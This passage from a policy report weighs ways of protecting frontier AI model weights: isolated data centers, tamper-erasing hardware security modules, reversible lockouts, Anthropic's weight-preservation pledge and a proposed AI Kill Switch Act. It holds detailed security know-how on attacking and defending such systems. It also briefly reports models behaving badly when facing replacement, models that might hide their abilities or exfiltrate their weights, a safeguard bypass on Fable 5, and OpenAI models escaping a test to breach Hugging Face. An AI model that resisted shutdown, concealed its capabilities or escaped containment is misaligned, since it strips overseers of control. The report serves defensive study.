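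Current products don't offer all of this. Blackwell relies on the main processor's enclave, and the vendors exclude physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues also point to a weakness against what they call composition attacks. A compromised server might combine small operations, each approved separately by the laboratory, in a way that leaks data. Signatures don't prevent this, because every piece of code involved has a valid one.

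They see two promising remedies. In the first, used in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, the accelerator's firmware checks the sequence of tasks as well as each task. In the second, the laboratory merges many small operations into larger programs and verifies that these don't leak data, alone or in combination. This wouldn't require the chip maker's cooperation, but it could mean more engineering work for the laboratory.

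Chip makers must add such features before they finalize a design, and the features take years to develop. The draft leaves open whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time. A laboratory can start on its walls and data cap without waiting for these accelerators, which is a practical advantage of putting isolation first. But few people in the field want to rely on isolation alone. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted also ranked a tamper-proof module for holding weights eighth in importance.

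### RAND's stripped-down data center

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes buildings designed from the start to run finished models under SL5 protection. Because no training would happen there, these buildings would avoid many of the connections and software changes that the SL5 draft has to accommodate.

The design divides the system into separate parts and uses data diodes, devices that physically let data pass in only one direction. A diode on the incoming side would let questions in and nothing out. But answers still have to leave the system, and a diode that lets them out would also let out pieces of the weights.

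Much therefore depends on the rules for passing data between the parts. RAND wants engineers to verify these rules formally, which means proving mathematically that they meet a written specification. The proof doesn't cover anything the specification omits. Proofs are much easier to produce for small, simple components, so RAND keeps features to a minimum.

Comer, who works at RAND, and Young (2026) began with the losses they wanted to prevent, then removed every step and feature the data center could do without, in a March slide presentation titled *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. The resulting design has custom equipment, fixed software, no networking, few people on site and tight restrictions on what may be brought in. Users would have to tolerate delays and periods with no service. Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside".

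RAND concedes that its design is unsuitable for general use because of its limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. It recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Emergency response seems an odd choice if the service would be as intermittent as Comer and Young's slides describe.

RAND also says that such a facility can be built today with proven technologies. But it recommends that others now begin detailed design and prototyping, so its claim is about the components and isn't based on a working facility.

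### How far ordinary data centers are from this

In July 2026, NIST published *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft analysis of the computing side of AI data centers. The facilities it describes are almost the opposite of RAND's. A gateway accepts requests from outside users, other machines move large datasets in and out, and several customers may share the same accelerators. Most servers also contain a small management processor that administrators can reach remotely and that runs independently of the operating system, so an attacker who takes it over can bypass many of the usual defenses.

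They observe that at the scale of the newest AI data centers, hardware fails every day and sometimes every hour. In an isolated facility, each repair may bring in a technician or a spare part, which is hard to reconcile with few staff and restricted deliveries.

Companies are also starting to train single models across several sites. Microsoft links data centers with dedicated fiber-optic cables for this purpose. Under the SL5 draft, a one-megabit-per-second link out of a weight zone would carry about 11 gigabytes a day, roughly 1 percent of a one-terabyte model, and anything more would have to go by disk. Thiergart and colleagues speculate about sites that train separately and exchange updates by disk once a day, but they accept that training across sites may be infeasible under their rules.

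Guo and Tomlinson mention limiting the speed of gateways at some high-security centers, and they recommend hardware roots of trust and confidential computing. But they leave the site perimeter, the building, the supply chain and the staff to a separate NIST project. Isolation relies most on these, so the draft gives little help to a company that wants to build an isolated facility. They also conclude that AI data centers have no established security standards of their own.

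General data center security standards have gaps when applied to AI training. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a policy group's review of the most widely used standards, concludes that they were not designed for training frontier models. They focus on traffic entering and leaving a data center, but the accelerators in a training cluster exchange enormous amounts of data with one another, often too fast for ordinary tools to inspect.

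The standards also do not adequately cover checkpoints, the saved versions of a model that let a long training run resume after a failure. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, so a laboratory that carefully counts its finished copies may still have many uncounted ones. The group recommended adapting an existing NIST catalog of security controls, as Thiergart and colleagues did for their draft.

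*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, draws on 21 experts and is more pessimistic about the data centers now being built. It finds that they are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers, and that energy and permit problems will push many of them outside the West, where they will be especially exposed. Adding security later is harder and more expensive than designing it in. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich agree that the size of the weights makes them unusually defensible, but note that foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems. Guarded buildings and disconnected networks can make theft less likely, but government experience gives no reason to assume they will prevent it.

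### The reply from supporters of attestation

Supporters of attested release answer that much AI work can't be done in an isolated facility. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights while models serve users, inference has to spread across rented accelerators, shared data centers and many locations. A developer renting a few racks can't alter the building or choose its guards.

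NVIDIA observes that business customers also want to process their data in places they control, and Amazon's on-site Claude machines are one result. Guo and Tomlinson call this a three-way "trust dilemma", because the model's owner, the user and the operator of the building each need protection from the others. Isolation helps the party that controls the building, which in these cases isn't the model's owner.

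This reply seems right about models that companies sell widely, but it has less force against the SL5 draft's main case, a model that a laboratory keeps for its own research. The difficult case is a model that a company wants both to sell and to use for research. Once its weights are running in a rented building, a thief can steal them there, where the training site's guards can't protect them. The draft lets a laboratory run lower-risk models outside the weight zones, so a company could sell those and keep its most dangerous model inside, but it would then give up much of the income from what may be its best product.

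## The case for destroying keys or hardware when tampering is detected

Supporters of destruction start with hardware kept in a rented building, where the owner of the weights can't choose the guards. Someone with the machine and enough time will get it open. Locks and steel only delay this, so the secrets inside have to be destroyed before the intruder reaches them. A device that erases its own keys can do this even if nobody notices the break-in or can get there in time.

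Companies that sell such devices make the strongest case. Utimaco's *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments*, a marketing article from a maker of hardware security modules (HSMs), lists places where nobody can guarantee physical security, including cell towers, customers' factories and satellite ground stations run by contractors. Utimaco says its device erases its keys before an intruder can extract them, which "makes physical security irrelevant". Engineers who have studied enclosures for AI chips are much less confident. But the customer sites where Amazon now installs machines running Claude have much in common with the places on Utimaco's list.

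Attested release needs this protection too, because it depends on each chip's signing key staying secret. If the chip erased that key during a break-in, the attacker couldn't impersonate the server later.

### How a hardware security module erases its keys

An HSM first has to detect the intruder. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the technical volume of a study on enforcing rules through AI chips, describes sensors that can do this. One design runs a fine pattern of conductor through the enclosure walls and continuously measures the conductor's electrical properties, which change if somebody cuts or drills through it. Other sensors detect radiation, lasers, abnormal voltages and sudden temperature changes. A battery keeps the sensors working when the outside power is off.

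Petrie and Aarne suggest using many sensors that can each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't disable the whole system by attacking a single point. More triggers presumably also mean more false alarms, which are the main complaint of people who prefer reversible lockouts.

The device then has to erase its secrets quickly. Thales' *HSM Zeroization*, documentation for its Luna HSMs, explains how a small erasure can make all the stored keys unusable. A Luna HSM keeps its stored keys encrypted under a single master key, called the key encryption key, and decrypts a stored key only while using it, in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Zeroization clears that memory and destroys the master key, which turns the stored keys into "effectively random blobs of bits". The device deletes these when it next powers on.

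Many of the triggers Thales lists for erasing keys are unrelated to break-ins, including a factory reset, a firmware downgrade, certain settings changes and too many failed logins to the security officer's account. Someone can therefore destroy the keys just by repeatedly entering the wrong password. The hardware survives, and its owner can set it up again with new keys. Thales also exempts a few secrets from erasure, including one that helps administrators recover the device after tampering.

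Another approach makes the key depend on the enclosure. A physically unclonable function measures tiny, accidental differences in a piece of hardware and turns them into a secret number. If that hardware is the enclosure wall, breaking the wall changes the number, which destroys the key without needing a battery or an alarm. The device can then no longer sign attestation reports or decrypt its data. Petrie and Aarne warn that producing the key may take seconds, while some attacks require a response within about a millisecond, so they would combine the function with active sensors.

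### What FIPS 140-3 requires, and how many devices meet it

FIPS 140-3 is the US federal standard for hardware and software that handle cryptographic keys. Its four levels are unrelated to RAND's five, although people abbreviate both as "SL". NIST issues the certificates. AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), a primer for engineers who use its chips, summarizes the physical requirements.

| FIPS level | Physical protection |
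|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components |
| 2 | Tamper-evident materials that also hide the inner workings from view |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that detects and responds to tampering at removable covers and doors, and resists probing through its openings |
| 4 | Detection and response over the entire enclosure, plus protection against deliberately induced faults |

From Level 3 upward, the response to tampering includes immediately erasing all unprotected keys and similar secrets. Keys stored in encrypted form do not count as unprotected, a distinction that Thales's method also relies on. Level 3 requires sensors only at covers and doors, so a Level 3 device need not react if somebody cuts through a wall, but a Level 4 device must.

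Level 4 devices must also stay secure when somebody forces them outside their normal operating range, for example by overheating them. At Level 3, the maker can either build in this protection or pass tests that simulate those conditions.

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with a Level 4 certificate, all from IBM and a smaller company called Private Machines. That count is now out of date because both companies' certificates came from an older version of the standard, FIPS 140-2. NIST planned to move all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to a historical list after September 21, 2026, and stop accepting the devices for new government systems. Certificates for a version of IBM's 4770 card (NIST, *Certificate #4558*, 2023) and for the earlier 4769 (sec-certs, *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module*) had that expiry date. The still older 4767 was already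 on the historical list (NIST, *Certificate #3164*).

A buyer who wants a current certificate has to look for one under FIPS 140-3, although the cards did not become weaker on September 22. NIST's *Modules In Process List* of November 30, 2026 shows two versions of the IBM 4770 still under review, along with a CSe-family module for which Utimaco is seeking Level 4. Private Machines had a newer device, the ENFORCER R2, awaiting review in September 2025, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. By November 2026 the device no longer appeared by name on NIST's list. It may have passed or dropped out, or it may be one of nine modules that NIST counts without naming.

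A list of pending reviews doesn't include devices that have already passed Level 4 under the new rules. The figure of four is from spring 2025, so the number of devices with current certificates could be higher or lower.

Buyers also need to check whether a seller's Level 4 claim refers to the overall rating or only to physical security. IBM's *FIPS 140-2 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2023) states that the 4770 meets Level 4 in every area that applies to it. NIST's *Certificate #3886*, for an older Utimaco model, gives an overall rating of Level 3, with Level 4 for physical security alone. The physical rating is the relevant one against an attacker with a drill, but the lower overall rating may matter against one who gets in some other way. Utimaco's *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification* announces a current certificate for a different product line, but that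 line is no substitute here because Level 3 requires sensors only on covers and doors.

### Four things that "destroying weights" can mean

All these certificates are about keys. "Destroying weights" can mean any of four actions, each of which addresses a different threat.

| What happens | Threat it answers | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| One device erases its key | Somebody steals or opens that device | Weights already decrypted, and copies on other machines |
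| One server erases its decrypted copy | An intruder is about to read the server's memory | The encrypted file and every other copy |
| An organization erases every copy it holds | An attacker is about to take over the whole organization | Copies that somebody has already stolen |
| The hardware disables an accelerator | Somebody wants to run models on it against the rules | All copies of the weights elsewhere, and all other accelerators |

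Erasing the key on one server does the owner little harm if the key service can send it again after a repair. But if the key service's own HSM holds the only copy of the master key, erasing it after one alarm makes every file encrypted under it unreadable, and the company may lose its model. A backup of the master key prevents this, but an intruder who sets off the alarm can still try to steal the backup.

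Erasing a decrypted copy takes longer because there is so much more of it. Petrie and Aarne put the memory speed of NVIDIA's H100 accelerator at about 3 terabytes per second. If one chip holds 60 gigabytes of a model, overwriting them at that speed takes

60 gigabytes ÷ 3,000 gigabytes per second = 0.02 seconds, or 20 milliseconds.

That is fast enough against a person with a screwdriver but too slow for attacks that require a response within milliseconds. It also works only if the chip still has power and executes the command.

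No enclosure can erase every copy of the weights that a company holds. To do that, the company would need a complete list of its copies and someone with the authority to order the erasure. An insider could misuse that authority to sabotage the company. The obvious reason to plan for erasing every copy is a military takeover, which is on RAND's list of attacks.

Disabling an accelerator does little to protect weights, because a thief can run the model on other hardware. To keep the model secret, its owner needs the keys and data deleted. Petrie and Aarne likewise propose that, where the aim is confidentiality, the device should delete its data and keys and make sure the owner finds out, so that nobody trusts the device again. They suggest that each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal and that staff investigate any that misses one. They reserve permanent disabling for stopping somebody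 from using the chip in ways its owner has promised not to.

### When a broken seal is enough

ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the study to explore flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. Each accelerator, or group of accelerators, would have a small processor that checks whether its work follows agreed rules, and an enclosure would protect that processor from tampering. A country could then prove that it was complying with an AI treaty without revealing how its models work.

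Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure is sufficient for claims about past use. Inspectors can check for damage later, and they only need to be confident that nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. Such an enclosure probably needs no battery or destructive mechanism, so engineers could build it sooner. They could also adopt the seals and round-the-clock cameras used to monitor nuclear material. Some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but it would be hard to do that across much of a data center without being detected.

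This reasoning is much weaker for theft. Suppose an attacker can open and reseal a device well enough that inspectors miss the tampering 80 percent of the time, and that inspections are independent. The chance of tampering with 100 devices undetected is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10 billion. But a thief who needs to open only one server has an 80 percent chance of avoiding detection.

An owner who finds a broken seal knows to replace the keys and stop trusting the machine. The seal may also deter an employee who expects to be the first suspect. But a foreign intelligence service that already has the weights may not care if someone discovers the damage a week later.

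Petrie and Aarne want hardware to respond to tampering by "overt adversaries", their term for attackers who don't mind being seen. Their example is a country that promises to follow certain rules and then openly breaks its chips out of their enclosures. A broken seal would prove that the country had cheated, but the country would still have the unrestricted chips. The hardware would therefore have to disable itself before the country could remove the controls.

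Petrie and Aarne mention several ways to permanently disable an accelerator, based on electrical damage, irreversible switches built into the chip, or heat. Irreversible switches would need the chip maker's help from the design stage, and the heat-based option is the most experimental. With any of these methods, a false alarm would mean losing the accelerator.

### Fitting an enclosure around an accelerator

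An HSM only has to handle small calculations, while an AI accelerator produces much more heat. NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. The company's NVL72 rack holds 72 accelerators, which would produce about 86 kilowatts at that rate. A tamper-resistant enclosure would have to release this heat without giving attackers a way in.

Petrie and Aarne consider putting the wall either between the chip and its cooler, where it must be very thin and conduct heat very well, or around both, where it must let air or liquid through. Air holes would give an intruder a way in, so they suggest filling the holes with metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path, and using radio sensors to check that the foam keeps its shape. The radio prototype they cite had so far detected only metal probes in tests, so this part of the design is far from proven. Liquid cooling looks somewhat easier, because the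 liquid inside could circulate in a closed loop and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall.

A product from Private Machines offers some evidence that a protective enclosure can be bigger than a card. HashiCorp's *Private Machines*, a page in the software company's partner directory, describes the ENFORCER SRX1 as a complete server with a Level 4 certificate and says that unauthorized people can't reach the data "even with physical access and even when compelled". NIST's *Certificate #3932*, for a related product, confirms that physical tampering immediately erases the device's secrets. But the certificate describes a key management service, which is very different from running a frontier model on a rack of B200s.

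Repairs are harder to solve than cooling. For security, nobody should open the enclosure once it is closed, but accelerators break. If each one had a 5 percent chance of failing in a year, and failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34 percent, in an enclosure with eight accelerators. With 72 accelerators it would be 97.5 percent, and the owner should expect three or four failures a year. (The 5 percent is only for illustration.)

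Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing in spare accelerators so the system can keep working after a few failures. They expect this to suit the NVL72, where the accelerators connect through a central hub. Google's TPUs instead connect in a grid, where a dead chip in the middle disrupts the routes between the others.

Smaller enclosures avoid some of this trouble, and an intruder who opens one gets fewer accelerators. But more data then crosses the boundary and has to be encrypted. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimated that for an H100, encrypting all traffic to other accelerators would take computing work equal to about 3 percent of the chip's capacity, and encrypting all traffic to its memory would take about 11 percent. Enclosing only the processor would therefore use a sizable share of the chip's capacity unless the chip had dedicated encryption circuits. A larger enclosure is also quicker to design,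 because it doesn't have to fit a particular accelerator so closely.

Deployment time is another obstacle. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, before companies finished building the data centers they were planning. They estimated that chip makers would need one to four years to build the protection into all leading accelerators, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for frontier work. If chip makers had started in April 2025, unprotected chips would have dropped out of frontier development between late 2028 and early 2033. Adding enclosures to existing accelerators would be faster, but they are easier to separate from the chip.

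### How well an enclosure would hold against a state

Petrie and Aarne conclude from the public literature that the best enclosures are very difficult to defeat. Nobody had publicly broken the IBM and Private Machines devices on their list, though someone had broken an older IBM model. They still think states can probably defeat the best enclosures now available.

This is an expert judgment, not a test result. Neither company publishes much about its defenses, probably because makers of secure hardware rely partly on secrecy, so outsiders can't easily check the judgment. Petrie and Aarne also mention rumors of more advanced protection in private US government projects. They think hardware security favors attackers more than cryptography does, which seems a good reason not to assume that a device can't be broken just because no one has broken it yet.

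They add that they can't easily estimate how much a state would have to spend on each additional device, which is crucial for a treaty. If it were $100,000, breaking into 10,000 accelerators would cost $1 billion, RAND's rough limit for an SL5 operation. A weight thief, however, may need to defeat only one enclosure. The first would cost more than later ones because the attacker has to develop the technique, but a state could spend its whole budget on that one. An enclosure good enough to enforce a treaty could therefore be too weak to protect a model.

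An enclosure is more useful when the attacker has little time. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues adopts building rules that require guards to respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is in the open, or within fifteen if it is locked away. An intruder who has to defeat the enclosure on the spot has only those minutes, while someone who can take the machine away, or who owns the building, can work on it for months. Supporters of destruction developed their case for these longer attacks, but their mechanism is probably more dependable against an intruder who has only minutes.

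Sensors in the enclosure walls also don't protect against an attacker who comes in over the network or an employee who copies the weights with an approved function, because neither has to touch the enclosure. Given how widely RAND's experts agreed about insiders, a laboratory with limited money would have reason to address insider threats first.

### What the SL5 draft and other standards ask for

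The SL5 draft is meant to protect against the strongest attackers, but it doesn't require destruction. It requires tamper protection for accelerators that covers more than the root of trust. Accelerators must be able to detect tampering, but the draft says only that their response "may include zeroization of sensitive data". A laboratory chooses the mechanisms based on its own threat model and risk assessment, so it could meet this requirement with accelerators that sound an alarm and erase nothing.

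The draft puts more weight on tampering that happens before the accelerator arrives. Chip makers would have to use anti-tamper technology during design, manufacturing and assembly, because someone who alters a chip at the factory can bypass every later protection. The laboratory would also inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. Erasing keys when an alarm is triggered wouldn't help against a chip that was compromised before it held any keys.

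The draft indirectly requires erasure in one place. Encryption devices on links between sites must meet at least FIPS 140-3 Level 3, which requires immediate zeroization. An encryptor would therefore have to wipe its keys if someone forced its cover open, while an accelerator with part of a frontier model in its memory would not have to wipe anything. This makes some sense, because two encryptors can agree on new keys far more easily than a laboratory can replace a lost training run. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether Level 3 is enough against state attackers, and say that encryptors certified by the National Security Agency, which are available to the US government and its contractors, may be preferable.

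FIPS 140-3 thus goes further than the SL5 draft on erasure, but it was written for keys and similar secrets. Petrie and Aarne go further by proposing that accelerators permanently disable themselves. A British government agency funded their research, but the proposal is not government policy. They propose disabling chips to enforce promises about how the chips will be used. To keep weights secret, they too ask only that the device erase its data and keys and report the tampering.

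## The case for lockouts that can be undone, and what a false alarm costs

Supporters of reversible lockouts want an alarm to block use of a model without destroying anything the owner can't replace. Computer security has three traditional goals: confidentiality (keeping information from the wrong people), integrity (preventing unauthorized changes) and availability (letting the right people use it when they need it). Erasing weights protects confidentiality but reduces availability. A hospital that depends on a model loses it whether a spy or a faulty sensor triggered the erasure.

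The arguments for this view are scattered across chip designs, a bill in Congress and a promise Anthropic made about its old models. People who propose destruction also worry about false alarms. Petrie and Aarne want some accelerators to disable themselves permanently, but their 25 requirements for such hardware include that false alarms be rare. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that when an enclosure's own structure supplies the encryption key, both the confidentiality and the availability of the data depend on the enclosure staying intact. Anyone who damages such an enclosure can therefore deprive the owner of the data.

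### How many alarms would be real

Petrie and Aarne don't say how rare false alarms should be, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose a company has 10,000 enclosures, and each one raises a false alarm once in 1,000 years of operation on average. Suppose also that real intrusions happen once per 100,000 enclosure-years and that the sensors catch all of them. In one year the company should expect

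10,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10 false alarms,

10,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.1 real ones,

and the share of alarms that are real is 0.1 ÷ 10.1, or about 1 percent. Over ten years, staff would investigate about a hundred false alarms and one break-in. Better detection can't improve this, because the sensors already catch every intruder. Only fewer false alarms would.

An alarm system can be worth having even if 99 percent of its alarms are false, as long as each response costs little. What a year of false alarms would cost the company depends heavily on what each alarm triggers.

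| Response to an alarm | Cost of ten false alarms in a year |
|---|---|
| Stop the machine until staff have checked it | Ten outages; at one day each, about 0.0003% of total operating time |
| Erase the local key | The same outages, plus ten reloads of the key and weights |
| Permanently disable the hardware | Ten enclosures, or 0.1% of the fleet |
| Erase every copy of the weights | The model, at the first false alarm |

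Permanently disabling hardware looks surprisingly affordable here. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would accept a 1 to 2 percent increase in cost in typical circumstances. Losing a thousandth of the fleet each year is well below that, and the owner could buy replacements.

Suppose instead that a single false alarm erases every copy. If false alarms are independent, the chance of a year without any is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.005 percent, and the company would lose its model after about five weeks on average. For a 99 percent chance of keeping the model for ten years, each enclosure would need a false alarm rate of about one in 10 million years, which is 10,000 times lower than the assumed rate.

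Each enclosure in Petrie and Aarne's design acts only on itself, so they propose nothing like this. A more realistic way to lose everything is to keep the only copy of a master key in one HSM. At the assumed rate, that HSM would have about a 0.1 percent chance of erasing the key by mistake each year, or 1 percent over a decade. Some companies might accept that risk for an ordinary database, but it seems high for a model that cost $100 million to train.

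It is also optimistic to assume that false alarms are independent. A bad firmware update or a cooling failure could trip hundreds of sensors on the same afternoon. The yearly average might not change much, but a company that had planned for ten separate outages would face one very large one.

The same numbers give a rough test for when to erase. With 100 false alarms for each real one, erasing on every alarm is better than doing nothing only if a theft would do more than 100 times as much harm as a mistaken erasure. Erasing a local key easily meets this test because the key can be reloaded with little trouble. Erasing the last copy of a model meets it only if theft would be more than 100 times worse than losing the model. If a lockout would stop half of the thefts anyway, erasing adds protection only against the other half, so the threshold rises to 200.

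Supporters of destruction can reply that a locked device still contains its secrets. If the device erases only its own key, it cannot undo the erasure, but the company can by having the key service send the key again. The two sides therefore have little to disagree about as long as another copy of the key exists.

### The backup dilemma

A company that keeps a backup can restore its model after an erasure, but a thief can steal the backup instead. If the company keeps no backup, one mistaken erasure can destroy the model permanently.

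Suppose, again as an illustration, that each copy has a 1 percent chance of being stolen and a 1 percent chance of being accidentally lost in a year, and that these events are independent. A single theft exposes the model, but the company loses it only if every copy is lost.

| Copies | Chance that a thief gets one | Chance of losing them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 2.97% | 0.0001% |

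The second copy nearly doubles the risk of theft but makes total loss 100 times less likely. The third adds almost another percentage point of theft risk to remove a danger that was already small. On these numbers, a company should probably keep one backup, guard it much better than its working copies, and be suspicious of requests for more. Research copies and forgotten checkpoints also add to the risk of theft, and the company may not remember them when it needs a spare.

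The dilemma is less severe for keys. The company can keep its backup weights encrypted and divide the key into pieces, a standard technique called secret sharing. For example, if any three of five pieces can rebuild the key, the company can still recover it after losing two, and a thief has to steal three. If each piece has the same 1 percent chances as before, the yearly risks of theft and loss are each about 0.001 percent. A key is small enough to divide among five safes in five cities, and nobody needs it in daily work.

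The calculation depends on the five holders being independent, which is doubtful if they all report to the same manager. Someone also has to combine the pieces during a recovery, which puts the whole key in one place. Recovery will be slow, too, though a company should rarely need it.

### Setting off an alarm on purpose

The false alarms described so far have been accidents, but a rival government or an angry employee who can't copy the weights might trigger a destructive fail-safe on purpose to deprive the owner of them. That only requires disturbing a sensor or, on some HSMs, entering the wrong password too many times, which is easier than getting a terabyte of data past encryption and a cap on outgoing traffic.

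*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), an overview of the kind of enclosure that Petrie and Aarne studied, addresses one version of this problem. It proposes keeping the tamper sensors and their response separate from the processor that checks the accelerator's work, so that a hacker can't trigger them remotely and wipe a data center. Someone inside the building could still wipe the enclosures one at a time, causing an outage at each.

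The damage from a false alarm depends mostly on how far the response spreads. A saboteur would need only one visit if an alarm can erase every copy of the weights, but if each alarm affects only its own enclosure, he would have to visit hundreds of them to cause a serious outage and would probably meet a guard. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests letting several tamper defenses check and trigger one another. These checks might catch a false alarm, but one defense could also set off the others by mistake.

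Saboteurs can also exploit lockouts that can be undone. An enemy may need a model offline for only a day during a military crisis or a cyberattack, in which case an outage the owner can undo would be enough. Reversibility helps most against accidents and against saboteurs who want permanent damage.

### Anthropic's promise to keep its weights

Anthropic has gone further than most in treating erasure as something to avoid. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), it promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model deployed for significant internal use after that, for at least as long as the company exists. It repeated the commitment in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* when it retired that model in January 2026.

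Anthropic gave four reasons for softening the effects of retiring a model. Some users prefer an old model, and researchers want to compare it with newer ones. Some Claude models behaved badly in fictional test scenarios when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. The most speculative reason is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Anthropic called preserving models a small, low-cost step that avoids "irreversibly closing any doors".

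In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the promise but noted that it lasts only as long as the company does. He suggested that Anthropic arrange for someone else to take over the weights if it shuts down. One more organization would then hold a copy, presumably with less money to guard it.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thinks Anthropic should not have promised to preserve model weights. In *On model weight preservation*, he accepts that Anthropic's reasons together make a considerable case, but he objects to keeping models to avoid provoking them. He argues that if an AI might become dangerous when a policy annoys it, the company should not have built and deployed it.

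His main objection is that the company may discover a danger only after release. Developers test models for dangerous abilities beforehand, but a capable model might hide what it can do, and users have often found new abilities months later. Häggström imagines Anthropic learning that a deployed model is extremely good at designing biological weapons. The company would need to shut it down at once, and he pictures data centers with gasoline in the sprinklers. Keeping the weights after the shutdown could be unacceptably reckless, because an outsider might steal them, or the model or a related one might copy them out.

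A reader replied that the company could move the weights to an offline, heavily guarded facility, let safety researchers study what went wrong, and set a date for permanent deletion. Häggström granted in another discussion that offline storage might make sense in some circumstances, but he doesn't want an earlier promise to distort the decision.

This reply works well for moderate dangers and less well for extreme ones. Anthropic didn't specify where the weights must stay or how many copies there must be, so one encrypted copy on a disconnected disk would satisfy its promise. But the published text has no exception for a model that turns out to be catastrophic. By the rough test above, someone who thinks a theft could kill millions might reasonably choose to erase the last copy, even if the alarm is probably false.

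### Nineteen days without Fable 5

A case from June 2026 shows the disruption a reversible shutdown can cause. On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one model, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted partners. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, it received a US government order to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it therefore had to disable both models for every customer. Its other models stayed online. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

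On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 after 19 days offline.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so others could check. It also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but blocks more harmless requests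 too. The bypass was real, so this wasn't quite a false alarm, but on the published evidence the response looks out of proportion to the danger.

Customers lost access for three weeks, but Anthropic could restore the model a day after the government reversed its decision. If the order had required erasing the model, the company would have had to train it again. The outage also affected more people than the order covered, because Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time. More precise controls would have made the mistake less disruptive. Anthropic switched off access without using any special hardware.

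### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026. It would apply to AI systems that were trained using more than $100 million of computing power, that the company offers to others, and that earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year.

Such companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, end all access to it, or suspend particular users. The Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version. It would have to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

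Under the bill, the department could order a shutdown after a "covered incident". Such incidents include a model resisting shutdown, hiding its abilities from monitors, or pursuing goals its developer did not intend. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day.

A company under such an order would have to preserve the model's weights. Suspending a model rather than erasing it lets investigators examine it and lets the company restore it if the order was a mistake. Häggström's objection also applies to the bill, because the company would have to keep weights he might want destroyed.

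The process for correcting mistakes is quick by government standards. A company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the department has five days to answer. If the department doesn't answer, that counts as a refusal. The model stays off while the company waits. The company can also go to a federal appeals court.

According to The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch*, the bill's sponsors cited the Fable 5 order and a recent incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Neither clearly fits the bill's definitions. The definitions don't include a user bypassing safeguards, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began inside a structured test, which the bill exempts. The definitions also don't include theft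 of weights by a person.

TJ Marlin, who runs the security company Guardrail Technologies, supports the idea in principle but warns in Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* that criminals could steal the switch, fake an order or demand a ransom. Marlin adds that nobody has defined what happens "when a false alarm takes down something critical". The Next Web reports fears that an administration could use the power against companies it dislikes.

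At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before it lapses at the end of the session in early January. In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators in both parties expected no AI legislation to advance. Kennedy, a Republican, was planning a separate shutdown bill at the time.

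### Kill switches inside chips

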